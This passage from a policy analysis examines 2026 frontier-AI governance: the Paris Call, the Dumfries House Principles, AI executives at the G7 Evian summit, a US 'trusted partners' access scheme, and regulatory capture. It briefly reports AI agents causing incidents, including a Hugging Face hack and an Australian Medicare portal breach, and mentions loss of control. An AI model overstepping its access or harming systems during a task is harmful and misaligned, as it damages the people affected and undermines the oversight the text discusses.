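- **Companies:** Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI from the US, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the UK.

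Four research and civil society groups backed the text: Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. The text stayed open to new endorsements. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Nobody has explained the omission, which could be a clerical error.

Emmanuel Macron wrote after the meeting that he had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone), but many participants did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, Stanciuc reports, but the US is not among the signatories, and neither are China, Google and Meta. None of the four is known to have given a reason. Germany, Italy and the EU are also missing from both lists of signatories, which include only five of the 20 companies that signed at Seoul.

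Washington's dislike of global governance might explain the American absence, although the Paris Call creates no international body. Google and Meta are unlikely to object to joint texts in principle, because six weeks earlier, in September, they had signed the White House accord, officially the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists President Trump among its signatories.

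That accord assigns the duties to companies, whereas governments in Paris took on a few of their own. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies promised, among other things, to monitor their models during training and use, and to make sure the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. A president who signs such a list of company duties acts more as a sponsor of the agreement than as a party to it.

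### What governments asked for on their own

The signatories of the Paris Call cite a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" among the efforts they are building on. Leaders and foreign ministers had issued that call on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council briefing. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and lists 22 signatories, none of them companies. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, and include Germany's Friedrich Merz, Canada's Mark Carney, Kenya's William Ruto, Singapore's Lawrence Wong and the Commission's Ursula von der Leyen. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, or because another country had joined by the next day.

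The governments made three demands, one each for companies, governments and the UN's members:

1. Companies should have transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region get access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
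3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

Much of this is softer in the text that companies also signed. That text drops "mandatory" testing before release, limits outside evaluation to cases where it is appropriate, replaces the possible international institution with a possible "cooperation mechanism", and omits the thresholds. Companies may have weakened the text, but the group of governments had also changed. France, which hosted the Paris meeting, had not signed in September, and 15 of the 20 countries that had signed then did not sign the Paris text.

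It is also easier to demand something of others than to promise it yourself. In September, governments could call for mandatory testing without saying who would mandate it, and their call bound no developer. In Paris, companies accepted a weaker duty for themselves.

### The missing risk limits

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes in the same report that it contains no shared risk limits. A shared limit would be especially useful in a joint text, because governments and companies would each know in advance what they had to do if a model crossed it. Suppose a developer found that its new model could break into most hospital networks without help. Under the Paris Call, the developer should disclose the capability and have a way to switch the model off. But it would not have to switch the model off, delay the release or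 tell a government immediately, and no government would have to act if told.

A defender could answer that the signatories promised to build a common framework for risk management, and that limits could be added later. Comparable tests have to come first, because a limit means little if two companies measure hacking ability in different ways. The support of SaferAI and Bengio's LawZero also carries some weight, since both tend to be critical of AI companies and SaferAI gave the companies' safety frameworks very low scores. But ministers at Seoul had already planned to work on thresholds two and a half years earlier, so the promise of a framework would be easier to believe if it had a deadline.

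### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, then worked with the participants on a text of ten principles, which it published at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

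Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the headings of all ten principles. Some concern frontier AI fairly directly: "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and human accountability "must hold where stakes are ultimate". The others cover subjects such as the environment, the physical world, fulfilling work and education. Each principle comes with practical implications. For example, if AI plays a part in a high-stakes decision about someone's health or education, that person should be able to take the matter to a human. Companies did not promise this in Seoul or Paris.

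Press reports disagree about whether companies signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC in naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, writes that the principles have no list of signatories. The drafter's announcement, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), supports Faisal. It describes people from these companies and Amazon as contributors to the principles, and quotes OpenAI's George Osborne as welcoming them, which is a weaker commitment than signing.

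No government is a party to the principles either, although Burnham attended the reception. The King has no power to commit the British government to a policy. The foundation says that the principles offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, and that it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Hassabis as valuing an initiative that "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values.

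Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles, but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot go on acting as if they alone decide what happens. In the foundation's announcement, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, lists what it would take to turn the principles into responsible practice, including details a code needs before anyone can break it: clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and the ability to step in when something goes wrong.

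### Compared with Seoul

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | Each company sets its own and must not release a model above them | None | None |
| **Deadlines** | Safety frameworks due by February 2025 | None | None |
| **Outside checks** | Independent testers, as appropriate | Independent evaluators, where appropriate and proportionate | No body checks compliance |
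| **Consequences** | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |

The Paris Call's main improvements on the Seoul commitments concern internal use and whistleblowers, which fall outside these four points. It is weaker on thresholds and deadlines, but the 2024 promises still apply to companies that signed both texts. The Paris Call credits the Seoul commitments with laying groundwork for cooperation. Mistral signed the Paris Call, but as of June it had not published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul.

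The Seoul commitments set a deadline for companies to publish their frameworks, so researchers could name the six that had published nothing. Critics of the Paris Call cannot draw up such a list because it sets no deadlines.

Governments and companies can add deadlines to a text after signing it. LaCasse reports that the White House task force and the developers did this for the September accord. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences for a company that misses these deadlines are unknown.

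## Has the executives' presence changed what governments agree?

The executives' lunch with G7 leaders at Evian probably changed nothing that the leaders put in writing, because negotiators had already finished the texts. Governments were also already discussing the plan that drew the most attention, which was to give "trusted partners" access to American models. The companies' influence is easier to see later in 2026, when executives made their requests in public and companies signed the Paris Call. Even then, other events explain much of what governments agreed.

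### How a seat at the table could matter

Influence can mean several things, and each would leave different evidence.

| What executives might do | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Tell leaders something they don't know | Governments adopt a point that their officials had not raised before the meeting |
| Set the agenda | Governments take up a subject after companies raise it |
| Make promises on the spot | Companies sign something at the meeting |
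| Bargain over access to models | Terms for foreign users change because of what a company offered or refused |
| Lend legitimacy, or gain it | Governments cite the companies' support, or keep treating them as partners afterwards |
| Steer the rules towards their own interests | Governments change a draft to match what companies had asked for |

Some of this would be welcome, since a company that explains why a proposed test doesn't work may improve the rule. The worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense.

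The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often want regulation because governments can keep out competitors in ways that companies can't. In one of his examples, American states in the early 1930s tended to set lower weight limits for trucks where trucks competed more directly with railways. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues, as David Sacks did against Amodei's plan, that costly safety rules for frontier AI could protect the largest companies from competition.

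Later researchers described less obvious mechanisms of influence that require no bribes or threats. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that lobbyists seldom convert opponents and mostly help politicians who already agree with them, by supplying information and labour. James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, suggested that regulators can adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. A private lunch with famous technology executives is a good setting for both mechanisms.

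Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews as a way for companies to influence policy, advocacy in 13, the management of information in nine and influence through status in seven. The experts feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or too much emphasis on some goals over others. The interviews show what informed people worry about, but not how often it happens.

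Proving that companies influenced what governments agreed usually requires documents. In 2023, TIME obtained papers from the European Commission showing that OpenAI had argued against treating general-purpose systems as inherently "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, while Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The European Parliament later approved a version with some of the changes OpenAI had wanted. For Evian, neither the drafts of the leaders' texts nor the companies' submissions are public, so the best available method is to compare what the companies asked for with what the leaders agreed.

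### What executives asked for and what governments adopted

The requests in this table come from the Evian lunch in June and the Security Council briefing in September. The June column covers the leaders' written statements, the October column the chair's statement on frontier AI, and the November column the Paris Call.

| Request | June | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US-led coalition or forum of democracies | Nothing | A high-level G7 group, as one option | A possible "cooperation mechanism"; the US did not sign |
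| Common standards | Only for assessing effects on minors | A coordinated approach to identifying risks, using existing standards bodies | A promise to build a common framework, with no date |
| Testing of frontier models | Nothing | Discussion of steps developers could take, including before release | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incident reporting | More sharing of information among cyber experts | A need to coordinate how members share information on incidents | Alert systems "essential", but no duty to report |

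Governments moved towards the executives' positions on standards, testing and incidents, but mainly in a statement that France wrote as chair and in a text that the US, Google and Meta did not sign. The request for American leadership made the least progress. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada backed the idea at Evian and that the lunch produced no binding commitments. Five months later, the US did not support the most detailed international text on frontier AI.

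The table can't show who caused the changes. The G7's digital ministers had been working on comparable risk assessments since before the lunch, and governments had their own reasons to want incident reports.

### The trusted partners scheme

The scheme began as a way to exempt a limited number of trusted partners from the American order of 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Three diplomats described it to Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*. One said that several delegates had raised it with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at the summit's opening dinner. Another said that the partners could be countries or companies.

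The name may have come from Washington, since President Trump's executive order earlier in June dealt with releasing new models to trusted partners.

Governments wanted access largely for defence. Mythos was good at finding flaws in software, so a bank with access could fix flaws in its own systems before an attacker with a similar model found them. Rose and colleagues report that no European bank had access at the time, and that the EU was seeking it to study what the model could do. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes the aim as stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China.

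Whether the partners were countries or companies would have made a difference. If France were a partner, its government could presumably decide which French hospitals and banks used the model, but if the partners were companies, Washington could approve one French bank and refuse another. Either way, the US would decide who was trusted. Al Majalla compares this with American controls on advanced chips and warns that it would rank allies by how much access they got. An ally that relied on an exemption might also hesitate to enforce its own laws against American companies, though nobody has reported such a threat.

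Approving customers wouldn't prevent theft, either. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (quoted in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

The leaders put the idea to the executives at the lunch on 17 June (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*). Ursula von der Leyen said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, and praised American efforts to make companies release them responsibly (techpartner.news, 2026, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). Emmanuel Macron wanted wider access to Mythos, but only Lutnick could offer it because the order bound Anthropic.

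Bitter lists the programme among initiatives that reportedly came out of the session with executives. The timing contradicts this, because Reuters had published the diplomats' accounts the day before the session.

Macron expected progress on access within weeks, and it came on 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted its controls after Anthropic agreed to security conditions. This removed the ban instead of exempting trusted partners from it. Complaints from foreign governments may have helped, but the known terms were between Anthropic and the US government.

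Ministers were also due to finish work on Macron's platform for democracies in September. According to BNN Bloomberg, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested such a body the week before, modelled on the Financial Stability Board. *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (La Presse Canadienne, 2026) notes that the board did not yet exist and that nobody had announced it.

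The formal follow-up to Evian was the digital ministers' online meeting of 20 October. The resulting statement, which 春夏冬 describes in detail, includes no access scheme or new platform, but the ministers saw a distinct role for the G7 in coordinating like-minded countries. By then, governments were talking less about who could use the best American models and more about who should test them.

Even the UK's testing of American models depended on Washington. In September the White House told American developers to stop sharing unreleased models with the UK's AI Security Institute. Butcher calls this an order, whereas The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes it as a request. Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the administration had reversed its decision, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka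 Narayan. The UK could lose access this way despite being a close ally that had tested American models for years, so being a trusted partner offers limited security. The reversal also covers only safety testing by one institute and does not extend to British banks and hospitals.

As of early December 2026, the June ban is gone, but access to the most restricted models still depends on each developer and on the US government. No G7 text since Evian gives criteria for becoming a trusted partner or lists those that qualify. On 3 December, Solomon was still saying that a global board had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

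### What the lunch itself can explain

The leaders' officials already knew the main risks, though the executives may well have taught the leaders something, since none of the leaders is an expert on AI. The G7's national cybersecurity agencies discussed AI in Paris on 27 May (ANSSI's *G7* (2026)), and two days later the digital ministers warned about its use in cyberattacks and weapons development. The leaders' text from the day of the lunch left out weapons development. If the executives' warnings had shaped that text, it should have covered more dangers than the ministers had listed.

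The executives also didn't put AI security on the G7's agenda. France had named it as one of four digital priorities by 3 February, according to *France says digital G7 priorities include security, AI uptake, children's safety* (Newman and Coin-Deleau, 2026). There is a stronger case that the companies set the agenda in September. Dario Amodei called for slower development on the 12th, and Carney proposed his board within days. La Presse Canadienne cites such statements by company heads to explain the alarm at the time. Solomon's board would also do some of the work of the testing forum that Altman had proposed at Evian. Altman may have influenced the plan, or the idea may have been fairly obvious and reached independently. Amodei, however, made his appeal in a public essay, which didn't require a seat at a summit.

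No company signed anything on frontier AI at Evian. The Policy Center for the New South credits leaders and executives with a joint commitment to protecting minors, including safety by design and more compatible national rules, but the published call on this came from the leaders. Companies did sign at Seoul, New Delhi and Paris, where the hosts had a text for them to sign. At Seoul the executives attended the leaders' session by video, so executives and leaders don't seem to need to meet in person for companies to make pledges.

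Governments clearly bargained over access, mostly with each other. A company could offer to sell its model abroad, but the US government could prevent the sale.

There is better evidence that the companies gained legitimacy. The leaders said finance ministers and central bankers should discuss AI's risks with tech companies, among others. Three months later, company heads briefed the Security Council. In November, the Paris Call used "we" to refer to companies and governments together. Macron also benefited, because he could present his platform as one that political and business leaders had discussed together. But governments had been inviting these companies to AI summits since 2023, so Evian mostly continued an existing trend.

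The hardest question to judge is whether the companies influenced the rules. The change that most suggests they did is the loss of "mandatory" testing, which was in the governments' own call in September but not in the Paris Call. However, the two texts had largely different signatories, so the companies may not have caused the change.

Governments also weaken texts without executives present. The G7 softened parts of the Hiroshima code between draft and final version in 2023. American reservations weakened the ministers' passage on data centres in May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. AI companies presumably liked that result, but the reported objection came from a government. Li (2026) argues more broadly in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that American strategic interests increasingly shape the global rules the companies are asking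 for. A text that suits the companies is therefore weak evidence that they wrote it.

### Other explanations for the same results

Four other causes explain most of the table, and they explain different parts of it.

The American access order explains the interest in trusted partners. Before 12 June, allies had no ban to seek an exemption from. After the ban ended, the trusted-partner scheme disappeared from the G7's published work, as one would expect if the order had been the main cause.

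Leaders assigned the subject of frontier AI to finance ministers, central bankers and cyber experts because of what Mythos can do. The model might help attackers break into banks, which finance ministers and central bankers help supervise. Kirton describes the model's release and the American order as two shocks that forced leaders to reconsider their interests.

Incidents with AI agents best explain what governments added in the autumn. The G7's ministers did not mention loss of control in May but did in October. In between, the public learned about the hack of Hugging Face and the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. The shutdown promise that developers made in November also closely fits the Medicare case.

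Much of the language about common standards reflects work that ministers had already begun. In May, the G7 ministers planned discussions on comparable risk assessments and wanted to involve the OECD and the international network of government testing institutes. The October statement relies on the same bodies, and it would probably have looked much the same if the executives had not joined Macron and the other leaders for lunch.

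These causes are partly tied to the companies, since Anthropic built Mythos and OpenAI's agents caused two of the incidents. Both companies influenced governments more through what their models did than through what their executives said over lunch. The executives' public warnings may also have made the incidents harder to dismiss as ordinary software faults, but the warnings and the incidents came in the same few months, so no one can separate their effects.

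### Apulia and Kananaskis

G7 leaders held no session with AI company heads at Apulia in 2024 or Kananaskis in 2025. If the executives' presence made a large difference, those summits should have produced noticeably less on AI than Evian did, or something different in kind.

The G7 summits at Apulia and Kananaskis produced more on AI than the one at Evian, where leaders wrote one paragraph on frontier AI. At Apulia, leaders backed monitoring of the Hiroshima code, and the OECD opened its reporting framework the following February. At Kananaskis, they issued a statement devoted to AI and adopted a common vision for quantum technologies. Almost half of their commitments there concerned digital matters. The G7 Research Group also credits that summit with new working groups and mandates for setting standards. In October 2025, energy and environment ministers, including those from the United States,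 added a work plan on energy and AI with 21 commitments.

Bitter accepts that digital commitments were a smaller share of the commitments made at Evian but argues that their substance more than compensated. The evidence for this is weak. It includes the agreement on "impartial evaluations", which in fact concerned minors, and the trusted partners programme, which no G7 text has established.

G7 members also tend to keep their promises on AI without executives present. The G7 Research Group puts average compliance with the AI commitments it has assessed since 2018 at 92%, compared with 78% for commitments on all subjects, though many of the AI commitments were easy to keep.

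Three summits are too few to show that having executives present reduces what leaders agree, and there are other reasons why Evian produced less. Leaders there also had to deal with Ukraine, Iran and an Ebola outbreak. Access to dangerous models is also a harder subject than AI for small businesses, which was a main theme in Canada. The comparison does show that the G7 can start practical work on AI without executives present.

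The G7 digital ministers' 2026 statement doesn't show what governments would agree without industry involvement. Since 2021, TECH7, an association of national technology trade bodies, has presented the sector's views to the G7. In 2026 it met in Paris on 28 May, with government representatives present, and published a joint statement the day before the ministers adopted theirs (Breare (2026), in *techUK joins TECH7 Summit in Paris to launch joint statement*). The presence of company heads at Evian also gave a few large developers direct access to the leaders. If companies do influence the wording of G7 texts, they are more likely to do so at the earlier, lower-profile meetings, when officials are still drafting.

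### Standing without duties, or help that governments need?

Critics can fairly say that the companies gained standing and accepted no binding duties in return. Neither Evian nor the Paris Call gave any government new power over the companies. Al Majalla describes them as seeking "a seat inside the room where the rules are written", though it accepts that their warnings may be true.

Companies' new binding duties in 2026 came mainly from the EU and California. The Straits Times reports that on 9 October the White House's AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models. Sixteen days earlier, Altman had asked the Security Council for a way to report incidents, which may have made the demand easier to accept. But the US had plenty of incidents to prompt the demand.

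The companies' standing at the summits also constrains them somewhat. An executive who has told heads of government that labs should not make the rules will find it awkward to oppose every rule those governments propose. The constraint is weak as long as companies can support regulation in general while opposing each bill.

The argument for including the executives is that nobody can write a workable rule without their knowledge. Before a release, only the developer may know what a model can do, how staff are using it and what went wrong in testing. Officials who had never heard about internal agents might write a law that applies only to products on sale, which would not cover the Medicare breach. They might also require a test that nobody knows how to run. In October the G7 ministers accepted that they would need the voluntary cooperation of developers, alongside independent experts.

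This is a strong argument for getting information from companies, but it doesn't show that executives should meet leaders in private. A government that can demand documents, as the EU's AI Office can, or that has its own testers, as the UK does, can learn from a company without taking its word.

If leaders want to keep meeting executives, they could invite someone able to contradict the executives, as the Security Council did with Yoshua Bengio. The head of a testing institute could fill this role. Leaders could also publish each company's requests before negotiating. Outsiders could then compare the requests with the drafts and the final text, evidence that is missing from Evian.
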